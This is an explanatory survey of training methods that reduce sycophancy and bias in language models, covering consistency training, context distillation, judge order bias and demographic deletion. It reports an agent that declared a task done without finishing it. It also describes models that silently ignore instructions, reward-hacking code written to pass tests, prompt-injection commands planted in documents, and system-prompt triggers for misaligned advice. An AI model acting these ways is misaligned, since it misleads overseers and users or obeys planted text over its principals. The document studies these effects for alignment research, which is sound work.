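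The answer-key variant has a different difficulty because the label that determines the student's target isn't in the prompt. When a new user names B, the student has to rely on something it can observe, such as its own uncertainty, which a model with 2 billion parameters may judge badly. There was a faint sign of success on questions that Gemma got wrong. The model trained with the answer key still followed 21% of right cues and 11% of wrong ones, compared with 61% and 58% before training. That gap is wider than the one ordinary BCT left, but the model lost most of the help it had got from right cues.

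### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning can use the answer key more directly, because the model tries out replies and finds out which ones earn a reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained Qwen3 models on questions with two options and a claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people believe option A is better". The claim was right exactly half the time, so neither following it nor opposing it was a winning strategy. They then tested the models on subjects that were absent from training. These are the accuracies of the 4-billion-parameter model:

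| Qwen3-4B | No claim | Claim is right | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Trained | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

A right claim raised accuracy by about 7 points both before and after training, while a wrong claim lowered it by 7 points before training and only 1 after. Consistency training failed to produce this pattern. The pattern is less clear for claims attributed to experts, which the models hadn't seen in training. Accuracy with wrong expert claims rose from 73.1% to 75.6%, but accuracy without any claim rose by much more, so a wrong expert claim now lowered accuracy by 9 points instead of 4. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had learned to verify authorities rather than reject them, based on a separate test in which expert claims were always right. But a model that trusted experts without checking would also do well on that test.

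A version trained only on wrong claims kept its clean answer 84% of the time when the claim was wrong, up from 64%. When the claim was right, the figure fell from 90% to 71%, so the model had started to move away from whatever the crowd supported. BCT could teach the same crude rule if its training cues were always wrong.

The reward in the main experiment leans slightly the same way. Apart from a small bonus for format, a right answer earned 1 point when the claim was right and 1.5 when it was wrong. Following a wrong claim cost 0.5, and rejecting a right one cost 0.3. If $\pi$ is the chance that the popular option is correct, choosing it pays more on average only when

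$$\pi - 0.5(1-\pi) > 1.5(1-\pi) - 0.3\pi$$

which means that $\pi$ must exceed about 0.61. A model that is evenly split should therefore go against the crowd. The trained model shows no sign of having done this, but a developer who wants to keep the help should probably use equal rewards.

### Teaching a model when to give way

Preference training can also include both cases where a model should hold firm and cases where it should give way. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models argue about trivia questions and recorded several alternative replies at each turn, producing a branching tree of conversations. Each reply scored a point if it contained the right answer, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. The researchers then trained models with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives,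 using equal numbers of both kinds of case.

The test was also split evenly between the two, so a model that always held firm would score about 50%. The three untrained models averaged 48.9%, and balanced training raised this to 63.9%. Training only on cases of resistance cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims from 61% to 15%, while balanced training cut it to 23%. But the models trained only on resistance did poorly on the balanced test because they also resisted good corrections. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced models' decisions depended mostly on how probable the models found the two answers. They switched when they gave their own answer a low probability and the proposed one a high probability, which is the kind of deference under uncertainty that Bayes-BCT was meant to teach.

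A model can do better still if it knows how reliable the source is. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, tested this with artificial two-option problems in which the evidence gives one answer a known probability $p$. A source then asserts the other answer and states that it is right with probability $r$. The chance that the first answer is still correct becomes

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

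and this is below one half exactly when $r > p$. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore change the model's mind if $p$ is 0.7 (the formula gives 0.44) but not if it is 0.8 (0.57). The model can't learn this as a list of trustworthy percentages, because the same percentage calls for different decisions on different problems.

DPO on such problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers lowered it to 50%. BCT is also supervised fine-tuning, so better targets may not be enough to fix it. This is only one comparison, though. A model that imitated correct decisions perfectly would also have learned the rule, so the problem is probably how easily the model learns the rule, not what the loss rewards.

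The model didn't learn the rule from ordinary preference data either. Yang and Yeung mixed examples of resisting pressure with examples of accepting testimony, but the right choice didn't depend on the source's reliability. As they gave the acceptance examples more weight, the model went from never following a reliable source to following it 97% of the time, but its rejection of a source no better than chance fell from 85% to zero. The threshold rule avoided this, but the trained model relied on what the source said about itself, even when a separate audit in the prompt contradicted it, so a source that falsely claimed to be right 95% of the time would presumably be very persuasive.

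### Evidence that arrives after the answer

Users also give reasons, quote documents and correct mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how training a model to resist pressure affects its response to real evidence. In the test, the model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?", to test whether the model yields to pressure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one, to test whether it updates on evidence.

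Before this training, models often did both. Across four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pressure 70.5% of the time and corrected itself after a note 60.7% of the time. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, it corrected itself 53.9% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to keep right answers under pressure, with or without added examples of updating on evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points on new questions.

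| Questions | Pressure training: yielding | Pressure training: updating | Joint training: yielding | Joint training: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, the training reduced the model's response to evidence far more than it reduced its susceptibility to pressure. On obscure facts, the model got better at both using evidence and resisting pressure, so resistance to pressure doesn't always come at the expense of updating. The results may differ because a note about an obscure person often gives the answer directly, whereas a fact-checking note requires the model to reconsider a verdict, and the training had just taught it to keep its verdicts.

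Joint training was clearly better for this model on fact-checking, but on algebra it made the model yield more. Across four models and four question sets, it reduced yielding and improved at least one of the two measures of updating in 10 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads were involved in both behaviours, much as Shapira and colleagues found with individual weights. Their experiments don't include consistency training, but the pressure examples resemble a strict form of it, in which the target is the model's own answer, checked for correctness. The results suggest that even checking the targets doesn't protect a model's response to evidence.

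### When the user wants the mistake

Some requests make sense only if the model accepts something false or strange from the user. For example, a user may want a quotation copied with its spelling errors, or may ask the model to suppose that π is 462. Chua and colleagues suspected that BCT would make models worse at such requests and tested it on three such tasks. After BCT, GPT-3.5's average accuracy on them fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

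The control, which was trained on the same kind of answers without cues, scored 49.5%. About 3 of the 7 points lost therefore came from further training itself, and between 4 and 5 came from the cues. Most of the extra loss was in two tasks. In Memo Trap, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known saying, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 63.9% in the control and to 56.8% after BCT. In Redefine, which gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning, accuracy did not fall in the control but fell by nearly 5 points after BCT. Copying sentences that contain errors was hard for every version, and the differences between versions were within the margin of error.

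Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had overgeneralised from ignoring biased remarks to ignoring instructions that looked misleading. This fits the results, because training it to ignore harmless suggestions about exam answers also made it worse at obeying explicit instructions unrelated to a user's opinion. When BCT pairs made up only 2% of a larger training set, the model averaged 49.9% on the three tasks, about the same as the control, and most of the reduction in bias remained. Diluting the pairs is therefore worth trying before more complex fixes.

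### Commands hidden in documents

Prompt injection means planting a command in text that a model will read, like the sentence about a bank in the earlier page on exchange rates. The model should ignore the command but still needs the rest of the text.

OpenAI's 2024 paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, handles this with a method it calls context ignorance. The paper ranks instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page or other tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model trains on the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked one. This works like BCT, except that the clean prompt keeps the rest of the document. *Meta SecAlign* (2025), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, also trains the model on its own replies, using DPO to teach it to prefer its reply to the user's request over its reply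 to the planted command.

Developers who plant a command in a training document know exactly what to cut. In a real document, an instruction may be information the user needs. If a user uploads a letter from a landlord and asks what to do next, the sentence "Send me the signed form by Friday" is an instruction in a low-ranked document, but it also answers the user's question. A developer who cuts every instruction from such letters would train the model to reply that nothing needs doing.

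The target can also be wrong when the developer cuts only the malicious line. A user who asks whether a page contains anything suspicious should be told about the planted command, but the teacher's input doesn't include it, so the teacher will answer no. The best reply to an ordinary summary request might also include a warning, but the teacher's targets will never contain one. A developer could add the warning to some targets automatically, since the position and wording of the planted text are known.

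### Ways to keep what matters

The simplest fix is to remove less text. If a user writes "I think it's B, because the solution turned litmus red", the developer can cut the guess and leave the observation in the clean prompt, so that the teacher can use it in the target answer. Similarly, if a client says that they accept significant risk and then names a favourite share, the developer should keep the statement about risk but can cut the share. This works whenever someone can separate the information the answer needs from the text that could bias it, which is easy in prompts that the developer wrote and harder in real conversations.

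Another repair is to mix in examples where the text matters, such as corrections, documents, redefined terms and requests to copy something exactly. These need no labels, because the target can be the model's own answer to the full prompt. Like general instruction data, they would counteract the other pairs once those began teaching the student to ignore users in general. None of the experiments above tested this mixture directly. Its drawback is that it preserves the model's present response to the text, including any tendency to accept bad arguments.

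Neither repair is much use for bare assertions, because there is nothing to separate and the model's own answer to the full prompt is the sycophantic one that the developer wants to change. The remaining option is to use labels, rewarding right answers on questions with an answer key and hoping the habit carries over to questions without one. The share of right cues then matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues made the claims in their prompts right half the time so that they would be useless as evidence, which suits invented popular opinion. If real users are right 70% of the time on some kind of question, training cues should be right about as often. With equal rewards for right answers, the model's best strategy is then to weigh the user's view against its own. The model will also learn how reliable those users were, so the developer would need to measure reliability again whenever the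 users or their questions change.

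## The reverse case: answers produced with extra context

A BCT teacher can give a poor answer because its prompt contains too little information. In context distillation, only the teacher's prompt includes the extra text, which may be instructions, examples or a worked solution. The teacher's answers are usually better than the student's, but the student may be unable to derive them from its own prompt.

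The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Collect inputs $x$, such as film reviews or mathematics problems. They need no labels.
2. Put the extra text $c$ in front of each input and record the teacher's answer.
3. Delete the extra text and, if the student should answer directly, the teacher's working.
4. Train the student to give the recorded answer to $x$ alone.

The loss has the same form as BCT's, with the context on the other side:

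$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Askell's team distilled a 4,600-word prompt into a model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would not have had the same effect. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list learns only that such lists are common, and doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64. Context distillation trains the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it makes with it. On many of the team's tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, though people who compared their replies preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

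Snell and colleagues gave the teacher a task description with four examples and gave the student only the raw input. The student's score on a measure of word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, with an input about eleven times as long.

Another of their experiments shows that a student can learn to rely on the wrong part of its prompt. They numbered four tasks and trained the student to perform whichever task the number indicated, then reassigned the numbers and trained again. When each task had its own kind of input, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the task from the input. When every task used the same mixture of inputs, the scores were 70% and 16%. A student will use anything in its prompt that predicts the target, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

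### Scoring the student's own attempts

In 2026, several groups made the method on-policy. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure as on-policy consistency training, but shows the extra text to the teacher instead of the student. Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without a system prompt and 66.4% with one written for medical questions. When tested without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy version.

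Both students did better without the prompt than the untrained model did with it, so some of the gain may come from practice on medical questions rather than from the prompt. A control student trained on the same questions, with a teacher that never saw the prompt, would separate the two effects.

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) uses one model as both teacher and student, and often gives the teacher the solution to each problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method in mathematics, gives an example in which the teacher sees "What is 3 × 4?", the answer 12 and an instruction to produce its own reasoning, while the student sees only the question. Researchers call the teacher's extra text privileged information. OPSD is popular because it doesn't need a larger model as teacher and because it gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement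 learning often gives a single reward for a whole reply.

### The averaging limit

Suppose a shop has two branches, and customers ask its chatbot when it closes on Sunday. One branch's system prompt gives the time as 4 pm and the other's as 6 pm. The teacher sees the prompt and is certain every time. The developer then trains a student on equal numbers of answers from each branch, without the prompts. If the student gives "4 pm" a probability of $s$ and "6 pm" the rest, its average loss is

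$$-\tfrac12 \ln s - \tfrac12 \ln(1-s)$$

At $s = 0.9$ the loss is 1.20, and at $s = 0.5$ it reaches its minimum of 0.69. The student ends at 50/50 even though the teacher put all its probability on one answer each time, and further training cannot lower the loss.

Hossain and colleagues prove the general result. The best possible student gives each answer its average probability over the contexts that might accompany the question:

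$$q^*(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \mid x}\left[p(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

The remaining loss is $I(Y; C \mid X)$, where $Y$ is now the teacher's answer. In the shop example it is $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit. It is zero only if the teacher's answer is independent of $C$ given $X$.

The student's wording doesn't show its uncertainty. Every target gives one closing time, and none includes the fact that the time depends on the branch, so the student answers every customer confidently and is wrong half the time.

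On-policy methods that reverse the divergence have a different optimum. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, describe it as the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, which favours answers that no teacher rules out. Suppose the two branches' teachers also give some probability to a vague answer, "in the evening":

| Answer | Teacher, first branch | Teacher, second branch | Ordinary average | Geometric mean, rescaled |
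|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 34% |
| 6 pm | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 34% |
| In the evening | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |

The vague answer gets almost a third of the probability although neither teacher thought it likely.

The limit applies less strictly to mathematics. Hossain and colleagues note that a problem determines its solution, so a sufficiently capable student could work out what the teacher was shown. The limit then depends on how much of the solution the particular student can recover.

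### Why a teacher's advantage may not transfer

To measure how much a solution helps the teacher, Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the model continue from there, with or without extra text. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Text available when the model resumes | Failed attempts, 1.7B model | Failed attempts, 4B model | Successful attempts, 1.7B model |
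|---|---|---|---|
| The worked solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| The final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| A solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| Nothing | 37% | 50% | 95% |

The smaller model recovered 77% of its failed attempts when it could see the solution, compared with 37% without it. Most failed attempts in training had run out of space, which helps explain why the model could often finish them without help.

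The advantage is largest on failed attempts, but there it also depends most on text the student won't have. A teacher with the solution in its context can steer a muddled attempt towards a particular substitution because the solution shows that it works. The student learns to make that substitution in similar-looking places without learning when it works. In these experiments, OPSD improved competition mathematics scores by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model, 1.98 for the 4B model and only 0.14 for the 8B model.

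Hossain and colleagues therefore trained only on attempts that reached the right answer, and replaced the teacher's worked solution with another of the model's attempts, usually an unsuccessful one. The gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points. Most of these scores come from single training runs, and the new method generated eight attempts per problem, so the comparison is only suggestive. Robert and Qader warn that changing one answer in a thirty-question competition moves the score by more than three points.

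Further evidence against training on failures comes from *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which restricted on-policy distillation to problems that the student failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, but the same procedure raised it by 4.6 points when it didn't concentrate on failures. Robert and Qader cite a study that found the opposite, that the teacher helps mainly on mistaken attempts. But that study compared the direction of the training updates with an ideal direction, which is a less direct test than measuring accuracy after training.

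Qiu and Agarwal (2026) made the most thorough check of whether the solution matters, in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. On problems that an 8B model had failed in all twelve attempts, the teacher scored 59% with the solution and 0% without it. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution caught only 13% to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. Evidently, a teacher can reach the answer by following the solution, without locating the student's mistake.

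They then trained students with teachers that saw the solution and with teachers that saw only the problem. They used Qwen3 models, which can write a long block of reasoning before replying, and this block can be switched on or off. The largest gains came when a teacher with the block on trained a student with it off. In that setup, students whose teachers had not seen the solution scored higher, by 15 points for the 4B model and 9 for the 8B model. (The 1.7B model's difference of 1 point could be chance.) The students had apparently learned from the teacher's reasoning mode, and the solution either didn't help or made the training less effective. When the researchers switched the block on for the final test, the choice of teacher made little difference.

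Hossain's measurements also support this. In the 1.7B model, the switch to reasoning mode accounted for 55% of the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the content of the solution for only 30%. Showing that privileged information caused a gain therefore requires a control whose teacher differs only in lacking that information.

### Shared rules and facts about one input

Zhu and colleagues found that OPSD works when the teacher's extra text is a rule that applies to every example, and fails when it is the answer to one problem. Their students absorbed system prompts without losing accuracy and learned conversational styles quickly, but did not benefit from solutions to mathematics problems. The averaging limit explains the difference, because when the same system prompt accompanies every question, there is only one context and so no averaging across contexts.

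*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different design, where a small model learns to write advice for a larger system. The teacher wrote its advice after seeing the graded answers. The small model learned general lessons well, such as which kind of instruction fixes which kind of failure, but it learned specific details only if it could read them from the request. For online shopping, the useful detail was often the size or colour to select, which the customer had stated. For database queries, it was which tables to use, but the small model couldn't see the database's structure. Its advice achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that the teacher's did.

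Robert and Qader's review suggests a better dividing line: privileged information helps if the student can reconstruct it at inference time. The idea comes partly from robotics. A driving program that is given the exact position of every car can train one that has only a camera, because the camera image also shows where the cars are.

Two results in the review don't fit a simple split between rules and facts. In one experiment, a critique that rewrote only the faulty steps of an attempt worked better as privileged text than the worked solution did, by 5.27 points. In another, where a strong model taught a weaker one, students scored 71.3% on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher was given step-by-step hints, 63.0% when it was given nothing extra, and 59.5% when it was given the final answer. Critiques and hints are specific to one problem, but a student could have produced a hint like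 "try substituting for $x + y$" itself, which isn't true of a final answer such as 731.

Developers can't easily judge in advance what a student can reconstruct, and hints are not always safe. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) applied OPSD to an agent that edits videos. Showing the teacher reference answers barely changed the agent's score, from 0.284 to 0.277, but showing the teacher suggestions for each turn cut the score to 0.044. The shared-rule finding is therefore a sound default, and whether the student can reconstruct the extra context explains many of the exceptions, but developers still have to test each kind of hint.

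### Students that act as if they had seen the context

A teacher that can see a document may write "according to the passage", and a student trained on that reply can learn to cite passages it was never given. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) filters the teacher's replies in two ways. A keyword filter drops replies that mention the document. An agreement filter samples eight replies to each question. If at least four give the same answer, it keeps only the replies with that answer; otherwise it drops the question.

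Without the document, Stein and colleagues' student improved from 46% to 62% accuracy with both filters, and to 54% with only the keyword filter. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap between 62% and 54% is four answers, but the agreement filter also added about 4 points on public mathematics tests. Stein and colleagues consider the keyword filter essential, but this comparison doesn't test it because both versions used it.

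Neither filter catches a reply that uses a figure from the document without mentioning the document. Such a reply contains no suspicious keyword, and eight replies that copy the same figure will agree. Their agreement is evidence that the answer is right, but not that the student could have worked it out without the document.

The student can also learn to act like the teacher without gaining the information the teacher had. *DAPD* (2026) uses the term "privilege illusion" for a student that behaves as though it had the missing information. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the most common artist in a list of music recommendations. With detailed instructions, the model fetched the list, counted the artists and submitted the answer in two turns. After OPSD, the student also took two turns, but it queried the wrong service, declared the task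 done before counting anything and submitted a variable that it had never filled in.

In mathematics, the equivalent is that the student stops writing words of hesitation such as "wait" or "maybe", because a teacher given the answer rarely needs them and scores them low. The student doesn't have the answer, so it still needs to stop and reconsider. Robert and Qader report relative losses of up to 17% in models that rely on long reasoning.

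Some newer filters work on single tokens. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-OPD*, update the student only at tokens that the hidden context supports, to avoid training it on side effects of the context. Another method in Robert and Qader's review mixes the probabilities of two teachers, one that has seen the full solution and one that has seen only the first half of the reasoning:

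$$p_{\text{mixed}} = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}})$$

If the half-informed teacher gives a token a 20% probability and the fully informed one gives it 90%, the target is 62%. Training on such targets reduced the student's use of unavailable shortcuts by more than 20%, but most of that use remained.

### When the context returns

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a student that has absorbed a prompt often does worse when the prompt is restored, although one would expect it to do at least as well. The study tested 14 combinations of model and task, including medical questions, text games and mathematics. In 8 of them, restoring the context lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that the student had got right without it.

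The cause lies in what the loss leaves out. Context distillation trains $q(y \mid x)$ and places no constraint on $q(y \mid x, c)$, so changes to the shared weights can alter the second in any direction. Wang and colleagues' remedy is a form of consistency training. They add a term that uses the student's current answer without the context as a fixed target for its answer with it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{distil}} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\bar q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

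The bar means that this term doesn't change the model's answer without context, and $\beta$, usually 0.5, sets the term's weight. The term reuses replies that the on-policy method has already generated. It also limits the damage from restoring the context. If the average divergence is 0.02, for example, restoring the context can change the average chance of a correct answer by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}$, or 10 percentage points.

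The added term reduced the rate of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 points on average. But it also trains the student to disregard the context, which is harmless only while the context repeats what the student has learned. If a hospital trains its dosage guidelines into a model and later puts revised guidelines in the prompt, the model's answers need to reflect the revisions.

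### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

BCT and context distillation both sample an answer under one prompt and train the model to give it under another. Recontextualisation applies the same idea to instructions about how the model should behave. A developer might sample code under the instruction "do not write special cases to pass the tests" and then train the model to produce that code under "special cases are fine". The aim is for the model to avoid cheating even when the prompt seems to permit it.

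Inoculation prompting is for training data that already contains bad behaviour. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour, trains on the data, and removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it acts without the instruction. The weakness is that the instruction can then trigger the behaviour.

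In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used BCT to remove the trigger. They first fine-tuned three open models on reckless advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine, using a system prompt that described the model as one that gives such advice. Fine-tuning on this kind of advice is known to cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects too. The trained models almost never misbehaved without the prompt, but with it, 29% to 40% of the replies from the models trained on sports advice were misaligned.

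The researchers then sampled about 200 answers from each model without the prompt, put the prompt back and trained the model on those answers for one pass. Misaligned replies under the prompt fell by 96% to 100%. Training on 200 ordinary instructions and answers had a much smaller effect, so most of the drop came from pairing clean answers with the trigger. The repair also extended to paraphrases of the trigger, which produced misaligned replies at most 3% of the time in the sports models.

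This is a favourable case for BCT, because the clean answers were good and the removed text was known to cause the problem. Even so, a reader of the post asked whether the models had learned to ignore system prompts in general, and the team replied that the models might well ignore instructions to give harmful advice. One result suggests that the training did more than fix the original problem. When told to be a "malicious, evil assistant", the original models gave misaligned replies about 60% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the repaired models.

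Many developers would welcome that, but the model has learned to ignore the instruction without saying so, and it would be more honest to refuse openly. Including system prompts that the model should obey in the training data, such as a request to answer in French, might keep it from learning to ignore other instructions too.

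## When the bias is in the question itself

BCT needs a version of the prompt without the biasing text, but some biases don't come from any one piece of text. Two answers have to appear in some order, and a question about abortion has to use some words to describe each side. A writer's views or background can show in everything they write, so there is no single sentence to cut. A developer can rewrite such prompts, but each new version may introduce another bias.

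### Order and wording

Chua and colleagues tested for order effects by asking models which of two replies was better, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, then asking again with the order swapped. GPT-3.5 changed its preference 51% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. BCT hardly helped (49%, against 48% for the control; see the earlier table), and these differences are within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the training didn't carry over because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore.

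They also had GPT-4 reword 600 questions in ten ways each, using slang, typos or irrelevant remarks, without changing the right answer. Then they measured the entropy of each model's ten answers, which is zero if all ten agree and 1.16 bits if seven are A, two are B and one is C. The average was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for both the BCT model and the control, so answers to paraphrases became slightly less consistent. GPT-4 averaged 0.76, so there was room to improve.

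Newer models' verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% from Qwen3-4B and 76% from Llama 3 8B. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one judge scored 75.8% on a test with the answers in one order and 29.6% in the other. The preferred position varies between models. Among the reward models (models that score replies during training) in *One Bias After Another* (2026), one strongly favoured the last option and the rest favoured the first.

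### Averaging over the orders

Suppose a judge compares two equally good replies, A and B. A fair judge would pick A 50% of the time, but this judge has a bias toward longer replies, which adds 10 percentage points because A is longer. It also has a position bias that adds 20 points when A comes first and subtracts 20 when A comes second, so it picks A 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. The table shows what a student would learn from different targets if training succeeded completely.

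| Target for both prompts | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 40% |
| The judge's verdicts with A first | 80% | 80% |
| The judge's verdicts with A second | 40% | 40% |
| For each order, the verdicts from the other order | 40% | 80% |
| An equal mixture of verdicts from both orders | 60% | 60% |

Using one order as the "clean" prompt makes the judge consistent but copies that order's bias to the other. Training the judge in each order on its verdicts from the other order reverses the bias. Only training on a mixture of the verdicts from both orders removes it.

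The same idea works for any set of $K$ versions of a question, $x_1$ to $x_K$. The target is the original model's average answer, and the student learns to give it in response to every version:

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k), \qquad L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{KL}\big(\bar p\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_k)\big)$$

To build the training set, a developer samples replies to every version of the prompt and pairs each reply with all the versions. Replies that mention position need editing, because "the first answer is clearer" becomes false when the answers are swapped. Rate matching, as described in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, can avoid this problem because every version can serve as a reference.

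The 60% still includes the 10 points for length, because A is the longer reply in both orders. The two verdicts don't show whether the judge prefers A for its quality or its length.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured how much averaging helps. Their judges rated texts by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions, and the order of the list affected the choice. On two sets of texts, Gemma 3 27B chose the last of five positions about 30% of the time and the first 12% to 14% of the time, though every score appeared equally often in every position. The researchers compared the average of ten ratings made with the list in different orders to the average of ten made with the list in the same order. Varying the order significantly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for strongly biased judges,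 and never significantly reduced it.

Averaging also takes fairly little effort and compute. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, and for judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten. A developer who only needs a fair verdict can average when using the judge and skip training. Training makes more sense when the judge will make millions of comparisons, for example while scoring replies for another model.

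Several groups have trained judges to be less sensitive to order. *J4R* (2025) notes that judges trained on both orders as separate examples still become inconsistent on harder tasks. Its method uses reinforcement learning, puts both orders of a comparison in one group, and rewards the judge for picking the correct reply in each, so a judge that always picks the first reply is rewarded only half the time. This method needs labels, but *ConsistRM* (2026) reduces order effects by self-training on labels derived from the model's own judgments. *One Bias After Another* removes position information from a reward model's internal activations, which reduces the bias in many cases but doesn't eliminate it.

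### Deleting a person's details

A developer can delete names, sex and race, which makes them look easier to handle, but the model may then assume a particular kind of person. If it behaved like a careful reasoner, its answer would be an average of its answers for each group, weighted by the probability it assigns to each group.

Suppose a model approves loans for 70% of applicants described as men and 50% of those described as women. If it treats applicants whose gender isn't stated as 90% likely to be men, it approves 68% of them. A student trained on that answer approves 68% of both groups. The hidden default does limited harm here because both groups are treated equally, even though the target mostly reflects how the model treats men. The default matters much more when people need different answers, as in medicine, because everyone then gets the answer that suits the default person.

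Real models don't average this neatly, but evidence suggests that they have defaults. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compared five models' replies in social scenarios with and without demographic details. Replies without details were most similar to those for people described as middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born and Caucasian. The results for gender were mixed. *DAIQ* (2025) examined questions whose authors GPT-4.1 had guessed were male. The model's ordinary answers were closer to those it gave when told the author was a man than to those it gave when told the author was a woman. Because the questions were selected for a male guess, this result doesn't show how common a male default is. Developers can test for a default directly. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) did this by leaving a patient's sex out of a case and asking the model to choose male, choose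 female or abstain.

Instructions meant to make answers fairer can make this worse. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that such prompts led medical models to assign patients unstated demographic characteristics. Across 47 models, a small share of these additions changed the model's answer to a wrong one.

Deletion can also be incomplete, because the remaining text may reveal what the developer removed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which demographic identity leaked from the prose of de-identified résumés across nine open models.

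Still, deleting the biasing details works better than asking a model to imagine they are gone. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They treated each model's answer without race and gender as the fair one. Adding these details shifted Qwen's answers by an average of 1.34 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. Some of this may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, since the blind versions also used different pronouns. Telling Qwen to ignore race and gender raised the average shift to 2.49, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised it to 5.46. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

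Both instructions partly reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind ones. Giving the models answers from a copy that had seen only the redacted prompt brought their decisions much closer to the blind ones. This supports BCT's practice of sampling targets from a prompt with the text removed. Prompts redacted by a model still need checking, because GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its redacted prompts, and Qwen in 65% to 78%.

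### Swapping the details

The alternative is to write versions of the question for different groups and average the answers. In the loan example, equal weights give a target of 60%. The developer chooses the weights openly, whereas deletion leaves them to the model's assumptions. Comparing the answers also shows whether they differ between groups, which deletion alone can't do.

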